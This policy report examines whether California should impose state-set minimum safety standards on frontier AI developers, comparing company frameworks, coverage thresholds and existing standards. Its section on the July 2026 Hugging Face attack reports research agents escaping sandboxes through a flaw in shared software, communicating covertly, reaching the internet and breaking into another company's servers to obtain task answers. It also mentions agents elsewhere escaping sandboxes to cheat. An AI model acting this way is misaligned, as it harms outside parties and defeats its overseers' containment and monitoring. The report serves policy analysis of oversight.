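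The researchers gave each company a percentage on each of the 65 criteria and supported all 780 scores with quotations and reasons. They then combined the scores, giving the criteria different weights. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Group of criteria | What the group covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
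| Risk governance | Who makes safety decisions, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Precautions, and evidence that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Finding both known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and how it measures risk | 17% | 28% |
| All criteria | | 18% | 51% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% on audits and 10% on thresholds, and another scores 20% and 50%. Each averages 35%, but their peer ceiling is 55%, the average of 60% and 50%.

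The 51% ceiling is decent evidence that companies could write much better frameworks, because at least one company has already made each commitment it counts. It is weaker evidence that one company could carry out all of them at once. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality.

The table also suggests that a state minimum could help most easily in governance, where the gap between the median and the ceiling is widest. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so a legislature could require them without waiting for new science. A minimum for risk analysis would be harder to set. Even the best commitments in that area add up to only 28%, so the state would have to work out what good practice looks like.

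Under the researchers' ideal, a company would first state the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. It would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection. If a model showed that sign and the company could not achieve that level of protection, the company would pause. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Their precautions against losing control of a model were mostly research plans. That finding looks more serious now than it did in December 2025.

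The 18% median does not directly measure how safe the typical company is, because scoring was subjective, the totals depend on the weights, and a company may do more or less than it wrote down. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also assessed only frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly, using 33 indicators.

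### Different limits for the same danger

METR's comparison is more favorable to the companies, because it mainly records whether each policy mentions a subject. All twelve policies covered precautions for released models, some form of accountability, and how the company would update the policy. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven said the company would try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it, though a dangerous model can look safe if the test doesn't do this.

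The companies' policies differ more in their details than in their headings. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes their capability thresholds for biological weapons side by side. Anthropic's first threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI compared the help a model would give a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, referred to a person with only introductory biology experience. A model that could help only people with at least a science degree would cross Anthropic's threshold but arguably not G42's.

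A binding minimum could give these companies a common threshold. It would not settle how to test whether a model had crossed it.

Many of the commitments also leave much to the company's discretion. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards". Stelling and colleagues found similar wording for decisions as important as pausing development, and often could not tell who would make the final decision. SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, but better compliance would not help much when the promises are this weak, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to do whatever is appropriate.

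Some companies had also weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. Because there were no change logs, outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was a sensible correction or a weaker commitment. SB 53 improves on this by making a large developer publish each material change with a justification, but it doesn't stop the developer from weakening its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry as each company points to the others. A state minimum would limit how far standards could fall.

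Both comparisons date from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. California did not yet require companies to write these documents, so the comparisons can't show whether the law has improved the documents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested company-written safety rules in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives the fullest description of what failed.

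In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran their actions in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can affect. In many of them, the agents had no internet access and no way to contact one another. The agents got around both restrictions by exploiting a shared piece of internal software. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May.

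On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared software. The security team closed some of the holes and rebuilt the software, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its tests, and by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

The tests measured how well models could hack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks searched other companies' systems for answers. They broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents already had the right answer by then, but mistakenly acted as if they also had to pass a check on their method.

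METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated separately. METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In its complaint against OpenAI, California says the attack lasted about two and a half days, possibly because it counts only the main intrusion.

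Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and made it public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with catching it. OpenAI says an internal alert on July 19 led its staff to connect the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General alleges instead that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a statement on July 21 that its models were responsible.

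### Would a state minimum have prevented it?

The lack of monitoring is the failure that a binding rule could most plausibly have fixed. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A rule requiring such monitoring for any highly capable model with access to tools would have covered these tests.

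That estimate is probably a bit optimistic. It applies to the monitoring system in late August, after OpenAI had studied the attack, and the July version might have missed more. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it applies to its public products. When it later tested the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure on this kind of task could drop more than a hundredfold. But a state rule requiring those safeguards everywhere would undermine tests like these, which were meant to find out how dangerous the models could be, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. A sensible minimum standard would have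 to let companies remove some safeguards during a test if they added others, such as closer monitoring and stronger isolation.

A general rule requiring companies to test dangerous models in isolation might have changed little. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it worked, so the company could have told an inspector in good faith that it complied. The agents escaped through software flaws that nobody knew about. A stricter rule, such as a ban on any shared service connected to the internet, would have made escape harder, but officials might not have thought to write one before July 2026.

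The failure to pass on warnings is partly organizational. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it defines these incidents so narrowly that the warning signs in May probably did not qualify. A state minimum could require a company to stop a test whenever an agent gets unauthorized internet access, until someone understands how it happened. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in late May, it would have paused the runs about six weeks before the attack. Staff would still have had to recognize the unauthorized access and tell the right people.

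Unless the research model had reached the "Critical" capability level, OpenAI could arguably have run it without the usual safeguards and still complied with the version of its own framework in force in December 2025. As METR quotes it, that version required robust safeguards before the company released a model with "High" capabilities, but only "appropriate security controls" during development. Safeguards during development became mandatory at the next level, "Critical". Defenders of company-written rules could argue that OpenAI needed only to follow its framework, but if the model was below "Critical", the weakness would be in the rule, and better compliance would not have fixed it.

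California disputes part of this, alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, though those may include policies outside the framework. OpenAI said in late July that its safety committees would review the incident under the framework after the investigation. If OpenAI did break clear commitments, the attack is a stronger argument for audits and penalties than for state-set standards.

OpenAI's response is the best evidence for leaving standards to developers. By late August, it had paused some training, put its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of its more capable models. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. No legislature could have passed those rules in five weeks. But OpenAI adopted them only after its agents had attacked another company,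 and no state standard would stop it from dropping them later.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may be partly self-interested, since stronger rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals, but it weakens the claim that the industry regards SB 53 as enough.

### Incidents at other companies

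METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic has reported cases in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Its framework scored highest in the SaferAI study, so having a better framework evidently did not keep its agents contained. But one company is too few to show whether better frameworks reduce such incidents.

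The California Attorney General lists further incidents in which OpenAI's agents allegedly reached databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. GovOps's November proposals followed similar attacks, which CalMatters calls high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including why the agents misbehaved. Requiring this by law would not have stopped past attacks, but it might have revealed a pattern sooner, since a company that saw agents escaping in May could have learned from similar escapes elsewhere. That is a reason to improve reporting even if companies keep writing their own safety standards.

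Very little of what the public knows about these events came from SB 53. Hugging Face disclosed the attack because it was the victim. OpenAI then published its report and brought in METR and Redwood Research, though the law required neither. Voluntary disclosure produced a lot of evidence, but OpenAI controlled much of it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published the same day as the reports, covered what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

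### SB 53's enforcement record

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

SB 53 deserves some credit for that dispute. Since 2026, an outsider who thinks a company has ignored its framework has been able to allege a violation of state law, not just a broken promise, though only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A state minimum with specific requirements would make such disputes easier to settle.

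As of December 5, 2026, the state does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. This could mean that companies are complying, that the state can't detect their violations, or that eleven months is too little time to bring a case. The law gives officials no right to inspect a lab, so the lack of penalties is not good evidence of compliance.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has been more active since the attack on Hugging Face. In August he announced a formal investigation of the attack and said he would keep monitoring whether the AI industry follows California law. In late September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). These powers helped him demand information, but he says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

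### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the central allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

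The allegation that OpenAI misled the public concerns its earlier assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI has objected to being singled out, and the court has not yet ruled.

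The suit relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which fits the claim that OpenAI misled people. Public nuisance law fits the claim that the tests endangered anyone with a computer on the internet. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, but that law could still be relevant because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute.

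Other states may take a similar approach. A coalition of state attorneys general has told OpenAI in a letter that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

The suit shows that California can act against a frontier developer without baseline standards, but their absence makes the case harder to win. Bonta has to persuade a court that OpenAI's precautions were unfair to the public or created a nuisance, and OpenAI can reply that no law specified which precautions it had to take. If a state standard had required monitoring during internal tests of highly capable models, he could have cited OpenAI's admission that its monitors were not running.

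An earlier standard might also have changed OpenAI's behavior before anyone was attacked, whereas the suit came four months afterwards. If Bonta wins, the court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, but not Anthropic or any other developer whose agents have escaped.

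## What would state-set standards change, and for which developers?

If the legislature adopted GovOps's proposal, a large frontier developer would have to meet minimum standards set by the state as well as follow its own framework. A developer that fully followed its framework could still break the law by failing to meet the state's standards.

GovOps would apply the standards to large frontier developers, so most AI companies would have no new duties. But SB 53's definition of that group leaves out some companies and models that could be just as dangerous, and some proposals would widen it.

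### What GovOps recommends

GovOps recommends that California establish safety, security and transparency standards with reference to national and international ones, according to Lost Coast Outpost. A safety standard might require testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and a security standard might require precautions against theft of the model's weights. Transparency standards cover what a company tells the public or the state.

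California already has some minimum requirements for transparency, such as what transparency reports must contain. GovOps would add to these, for example by making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The change would be much bigger for safety and security, where SB 53 sets no comparable minimums.

In the September executive order, California said SB 53 had already "established baseline requirements" for safe and secure AI. That is accurate if "baseline" means having a framework and following it. The standards that GovOps proposed two months later would also govern what the framework has to achieve. This would set California apart from New York and Illinois. AEI groups those states' frontier AI laws with SB 53 as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

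### Who would write the standards

According to the Governor of California's press release, "the state" would set the standards. Lost Coast Outpost mentions auditors and standards in the same sentence, so a reader could mistakenly conclude that auditors would write the rules they check. Neither the press release's summary of the proposals nor the newspaper's list names a particular state body.

The legislature could write the standards into a statute, which would give them clear democratic backing but require another bill for every revision. Alternatively, the legislature could pass a statute that names the subjects and the companies covered, and tell an agency to write the details as regulations. No agency has the power to do this yet.

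Regulations are easier to revise than statutes, but revising them still takes months. A California agency normally must publish its proposal and accept public comments for at least 45 days. The Office of Administrative Law, which checks that agencies have followed the rules, then has up to 30 working days to review the final regulation. An agency can issue emergency regulations faster, but these normally expire after 180 days unless the agency renews them or completes the ordinary process.

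Governor Newsom wants California's rules "to move as quickly as technology evolves". Even rules made through the emergency process would have difficulty keeping up, and a statute containing technical details would fall much further behind. The most workable arrangement is probably for a statute to establish who must comply and what the standards are for, and for an agency to set and update any number or test likely to become outdated.

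### How outside standards would fit in

National and international bodies have already published standards that California could use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the International Organization for Standardization has a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how organizations manage their AI systems. Companies' frameworks under SB 53 already describe, among other things, "alignment with recognized risk-management standards", according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

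"Referring to" these standards could have different legal effects. If California copied a standard into its regulations, companies would have to follow it by law. If California treated the standard as one acceptable way to comply, a company could use another method but would have to show that it was good enough. If officials only consulted the standard while writing their own, the original would have no legal force.

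Copying an outside standard would save work and spare companies from conflicting rules in different places. But many of these standards deal mainly with management, such as whether a company has assigned responsibility for a risk and kept records, so a company could meet one and still release a dangerous model.

When a California agency incorporates an outside document into a regulation, it has to identify the document by title and date. So if the standards body later publishes a better edition, the old one stays binding until the agency changes its regulation.

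### From training to release

GovOps wants independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment, though each standard may not apply at every stage. For example, a rule on protecting model weights makes sense as soon as the weights are worth stealing, while a rule on monitoring customers can only start once a developer has some.

Suppose a company starts training a model in January, lets its own engineers use it from May and releases it in October. Under SB 53, the public gets no report on the model until October, and no outsider has to test it. GovOps's proposal would have outside testing begin during training, so outsiders would examine the model even if the company later decided not to release it.

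This is one of the more valuable parts of the proposal, because a standard that applied only at release would not have covered the models behind the Hugging Face attack.

### When a company would break the law

Larkspur, an invented developer, has a frontier model and $2 billion in annual revenue. It exactly follows its published framework, under which employees need a password to access the model's weights, any of the company's 600 researchers may copy the weights to a laptop, and a manager reviews the access log every three months.

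Larkspur has probably complied with SB 53. Its passwords and log reviews are weak precautions, but they are probably enough to count as a framework. If a spy bribed a researcher and took a copy of the weights, Larkspur would still have followed that framework.

Now suppose the state adopts a standard (also invented) that requires two authorized people to approve any copying of a frontier model's weights off secure servers. Larkspur would violate it from the day it took effect, even if nobody had stolen anything. Larkspur's own framework would be good evidence of the violation, because it openly lets any researcher make a copy alone.

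Suppose Larkspur's manager stops reviewing the access log. That violates SB 53, but Larkspur can comply in future either by restarting the reviews or by deleting its promise to do them and publishing a justification. It could not delete the two-person rule in the same way, because the state would set that rule.

A second invented company, Madrone, is much more careful. Its framework requires four people to approve any copy of the weights, but an engineer makes a copy after only two of them approve. Madrone has violated SB 53 because it departed from its framework, even though its precautions were still better than Larkspur's and met the state's standard.

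The Governor of California describes GovOps's report as building on the existing law, so companies would presumably have both duties:

| | Company follows its framework | Company departs from its framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice meets the state standard** | No violation | Violates SB 53 only (Madrone) |
| **Practice falls below the state standard** | Violates the state standard only (Larkspur) | Violates both |

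On its own, SB 53 penalizes Madrone but not Larkspur, when it should do the reverse. A state standard would fix half of this by penalizing Larkspur too. But Madrone would still have a reason to cut its promise from four approvals to two, since the weaker promise would meet the standard and be easier to keep. The legislature could reduce this problem by setting lower penalties for a company that breaks its own promise but still meets the state minimum.

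State standards would also simplify one part of the attorney general's job. Under SB 53, he has to interpret each company's promises in the company's own wording. With a state standard, he and the courts would interpret one text for every company, and Madrone would learn what the rule meant from a ruling against Larkspur. The text would still need to be clear, because a standard that required "appropriate" security would be as vague as many company frameworks.

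A violation could also matter in private lawsuits. California courts generally presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute or regulation meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of injury the violation caused. If criminals used Larkspur's stolen weights to hurt someone, the victim could cite the two-person rule. Under SB 53 alone, she would have trouble finding a rule that Larkspur had broken. The legislature could bar this use of the standards in the bill, and companies would probably ask it to.

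Companies may also ask that meeting the standards shield them from other claims. That would be a large concession, since California's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. If the standards were weak and gave companies this immunity, California could have less power over them than it has now.

### All AI developers or only the largest

GovOps's report recommends the standards for large frontier developers. The press release describes them more broadly as "Baseline standards for all AI developers", which, read literally, would include a small firm that builds a booking assistant on another company's model. The report is the better guide to what GovOps wants, since legislators are more likely to draft bills from it than from a headline. They could still write a bill that covers a different group.

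There are good reasons to apply the standards to only a few developers. A three-person firm could not afford outside testing at every stage, and it usually has no control over how another company trained the model it builds on. If the standards applied to every developer, the state would probably have to make them weak enough for such a firm to meet.

Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents under SB 53, as the California Assembly's 2025 analysis notes. So if the legislature followed GovOps's report, California could receive a report of a serious accident at a company that had never had to meet the state's safety standards.

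### Revenue and research spending

SB 53 uses a revenue threshold of $500 million a year to separate large frontier developers from the rest. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of danger, because a model's abilities do not depend on how many people have paid for it.

A hypothetical startup has raised $5 billion from investors and spends $2 billion a year on research. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, and uses it only internally. Because the startup has $20 million in revenue, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It doesn't have to write a framework under SB 53 and would not have to meet the proposed standards.

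The revenue test also lags, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a company earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it would not count as large until January 2028. A company growing that fast might release several models in the meantime.

One proposed alternative is to count a company as large if it spends enough on research and development, even if it has little revenue. This would cover the startup early, since developers have to pay for computing power and researchers before they have anything to sell. California considered a similar test in SB 1047, which would initially have applied to models above the same computing threshold only if training had cost more than $100 million.

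The legislature would have to define research spending carefully. Suppose an investor gives a startup $1.5 billion worth of computing time in exchange for shares. The startup pays no cash but can train the same model as a company that paid full price. A sensible definition would count the computing time at its market value. It would also count spending by affiliates, as the revenue test does, so a company could not avoid the standards by moving its researchers to a subsidiary.

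Research spending works better as an addition to the revenue test than as a replacement. A profitable company might spend little to train a frontier model, perhaps because it already owned the chips or had copied methods that others had paid to develop. A spending test alone could miss that company, but the law would still cover it if meeting either test were enough. Drugmakers and car companies with huge research budgets would not be affected, because a company must also have trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

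### How much training is 10^26 operations?

A standard approximation is that training a language model takes:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words it processes during training. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, or about six in total.

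Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should include only these active parameters. A model with 500 billion active parameters takes 6 × 500 billion, or 3 × 10^12, operations per token, so it reaches SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
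| 50 billion | 333 trillion |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 500 billion | 33 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion |

As the table shows, a developer would need ten times as much text to reach the threshold with a 50-billion-parameter model as with a 500-billion-parameter model.

By this arithmetic, two open-weight models from 2024, which anyone can download and run, fall below the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, all active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would overstate DeepSeek's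 figure 18-fold.

The calculation is harder for newer models because developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning, which also counts towards the threshold. In reinforcement learning, the model generates practice answers and then learns from them. SB 53 doesn't specify whether generating the answers counts.

Counting the operations a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning could decide whether it is covered. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 20 trillion tokens of practice answers and learns from all of them. The learning takes another 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold of 10^26. Generating the answers takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 0.8 ×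 10^25. If those operations count, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

The natural reading is that it counts, since the model can't do this kind of learning without the answers. A new statute could easily settle the point, and should, because a developer close to the threshold would have a strong reason to choose the other reading.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

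Computing power is a useful first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a dangerous ability that first appeared at 10^26 operations would need only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later.

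Developers can also make small models more capable in ways that the threshold may miss. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. The small model may pick up much of the larger model's ability, but SB 53 doesn't clearly count the computing power that went into the larger model. Another is letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which uses a lot of computing power but isn't training.

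For these reasons, another proposal would extend coverage to dangerous models below 10^26 operations. This would partly answer Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialized models.

The gap exists even at companies that SB 53 already covers. A large developer's framework applies to its "frontier models", according to the California Assembly's summary of current law. Suppose a large developer also trains a specialized biology model with 5 × 10^24 operations, one-twentieth of the threshold for a frontier model. Its framework doesn't have to cover the biology model, even if that model is better at designing viruses than the company's other models.

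The table below compares the tests on five invented cases. The research-spending test starts at $1 billion a year here, a figure chosen only for illustration. The last column shows the results if the legislature lowers the computing threshold for dangerous models but keeps the revenue test.

| Developer and model | SB 53's current tests | With a research-spending test added | With dangerous smaller models added |
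|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab with $20 billion in revenue; general model, 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and $2 billion in research spending; general model, 2 × 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| The same established lab; dangerous biology model, 5 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Open-weight lab with $30 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending; dangerous efficient model, 2 × 10^25 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
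| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue; harmless customer-service model, 10^23 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

No version covers the open-weight lab because each applies only to companies that meet both a test of their model and a test of their size. Even if the legislature adopted both proposals, this lab's revenue and research spending would be too low. To cover it, the legislature would have to drop the size test for models that prove dangerous.

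Open-weight developers are especially likely to have this profile, because they give away the product that other companies sell. Some belong to large groups, such as Meta, and would easily pass the revenue test, but an independent lab might not. Yet its mistakes are harder to correct, because it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A security standard for weights would do little once the lab had published them, so any useful standard would have to apply before release.

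If a small company downloads an open-weight frontier model and spends only a few thousand dollars on further training, the original training run arguably counts towards its compute total, which would make the company a frontier developer. The size test now exempts it from most duties, but it would lose that exemption if the legislature dropped the size test for dangerous models without an exception for minor changes.

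The hardest part of covering dangerous small models is identifying them. A company may not know its model is dangerous until it runs tests, but it may not have to run them unless the law already covers the model. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as their abilities and number of users, even if they fall below the Act's computing threshold. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

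California could do something similar, but it would need officials who could judge a model's abilities, and companies would be less sure whether the law applied to them. A less demanding option would be to give a short screening test to models above a lower computing-power threshold and apply the full standards only to those that did badly. The screening would still miss a narrow biology model if the threshold were too high.

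The state could most easily start with companies that already count as large frontier developers. They have testing teams and safety frameworks, so the state could require them to screen their smaller models without extending the rules to any new company. This would close the gap in the third row of the table. The fourth row is a harder choice, because covering the open-weight lab would impose costly duties on a company with $30 million in revenue.

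## What could a baseline standard require in practice?

California has not decided what its standards would contain. GovOps wants the state to draw on national and international standards, and several are available. Most of them identify the risks a company should manage but let the company decide how much protection is enough, so California would have to set that level itself.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

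The closest thing to a ready-made text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the Code. According to the European Commission, the chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs it makes ten commitments:

- write a safety and security framework, follow it and keep it up to date;
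- identify the large-scale risks, which the EU calls systemic risks, that each model could pose;
- analyze those risks, partly by testing the model;
- decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead;
- add safeguards to the model;
- protect the model from theft;
- send regulators a report on each model;
- make particular people responsible for managing the risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
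- keep records and publish summaries where necessary.

The Code is more demanding than SB 53 in several ways. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A company must report the theft of a model's weights within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has been hurt.

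Some of the security measures are specific enough for an outsider to check. For unreleased models, the Code calls for a register of every device that stores the weights, and for at least 256-bit encryption. A company may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

The Code is much less specific about the most important question, which is how much risk is acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for that and chooses which attackers its security should stop. An earlier draft set a minimum for security, using a scale from the research organization RAND, but the final version dropped that minimum. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. This is true of the steps a company must take, but the Code sets no minimum for how safe the model has to be afterwards. If California copied the chapter word for word,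 companies would still decide how much risk to accept.

The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported that enforcement would begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that signed the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refused, as Meta did in 2025, have to show this some other way. A signatory that ignores a commitment doesn't automatically break the law, but it can no longer rely on the Code as proof of compliance.

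Borrowing from the Code would create fairly little extra work for the companies California wants to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already follows the Code's sequence of identifying, analyzing and accepting risks, and has tiers for the same four dangers. It also has a section on critical safety incidents, which is SB 53's term. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. That shows the measures are familiar, though a relevant passage may promise much less than the measure requires.

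### NIST, CAISI and ISO

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups a company's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has a list of desired outcomes, such as evaluating a system's security and documenting the results. The framework covers every kind of AI, from hiring software to chatbots, and NIST deliberately didn't set how much risk a company may tolerate.

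Under the NIST framework, an auditor could check that a company evaluated its security and recorded the results, but would have no basis for failing a company whose results were bad. To fill this gap, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, identify the most important activities for frontier developers and write a detailed catalog of measures for each. NIST already has a catalog like this for cybersecurity, with more than a thousand measures for protecting federal computer systems, and agencies choose from it according to how sensitive a system is.

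NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, works specifically on advanced models. In January 2025, the Safety Institute published a draft guide on the misuse of models for weapons and cyberattacks. It advises developers to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before building it, ensure they can prevent theft of the weights, and release the model only once they have the misuse risk under control. In January 2026, CAISI published a draft guide to running automated tests of language models and reporting the results. These drafts are much closer to what California needs than the general framework is, but they are still advice and leave the developer to decide when risk is under control.

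Outsiders can check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) more easily than with the other documents, because accredited firms already audit companies against it and issue certificates. The standard requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 measures, and the company must identify any it left out and explain why.

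ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a company's management system rather than its models. It sets no limit on biological risk, so an auditor would have none to cite if an authorized executive accepted the risk that a model might help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 and has since reported agents escaping from their test environments. ISO/IEC 42001 could still supply organizational requirements for a California standard, such as internal audits, which most companies' frameworks lacked in 2025.

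### Five levels of security for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a data center. It defines five security levels based on which attackers a company could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers | People, time and budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
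| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

On this scale, "level 3" means that a company expects to stop a criminal gang from stealing its weights, but probably not a foreign intelligence agency. Companies are usually vaguer, and a legislator learns almost nothing from reading that one protects its weights "robustly." RAND also suggested security measures for each level. An auditor can check each measure but has to judge whether together they meet the level.

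The levels already need updating. RAND described attackers by how many people they had, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 AI agents and no human hackers. One criminal with several hundred agents may now be able to do what took ten professionals in 2024. If so, a company that met level 3 two years ago may no longer meet it with the same security. If a state standard used a RAND level, someone would have to redefine the attackers regularly.

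RAND concluded that companies could not reach Level 5 without government help. If California required Level 5 for a model, a company might have no lawful way to train it. The legislature could decide that this is the right result for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it should do so deliberately.

### Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models

A tiered standard would require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. A single security level for every model would be too strict for some and too weak for others.

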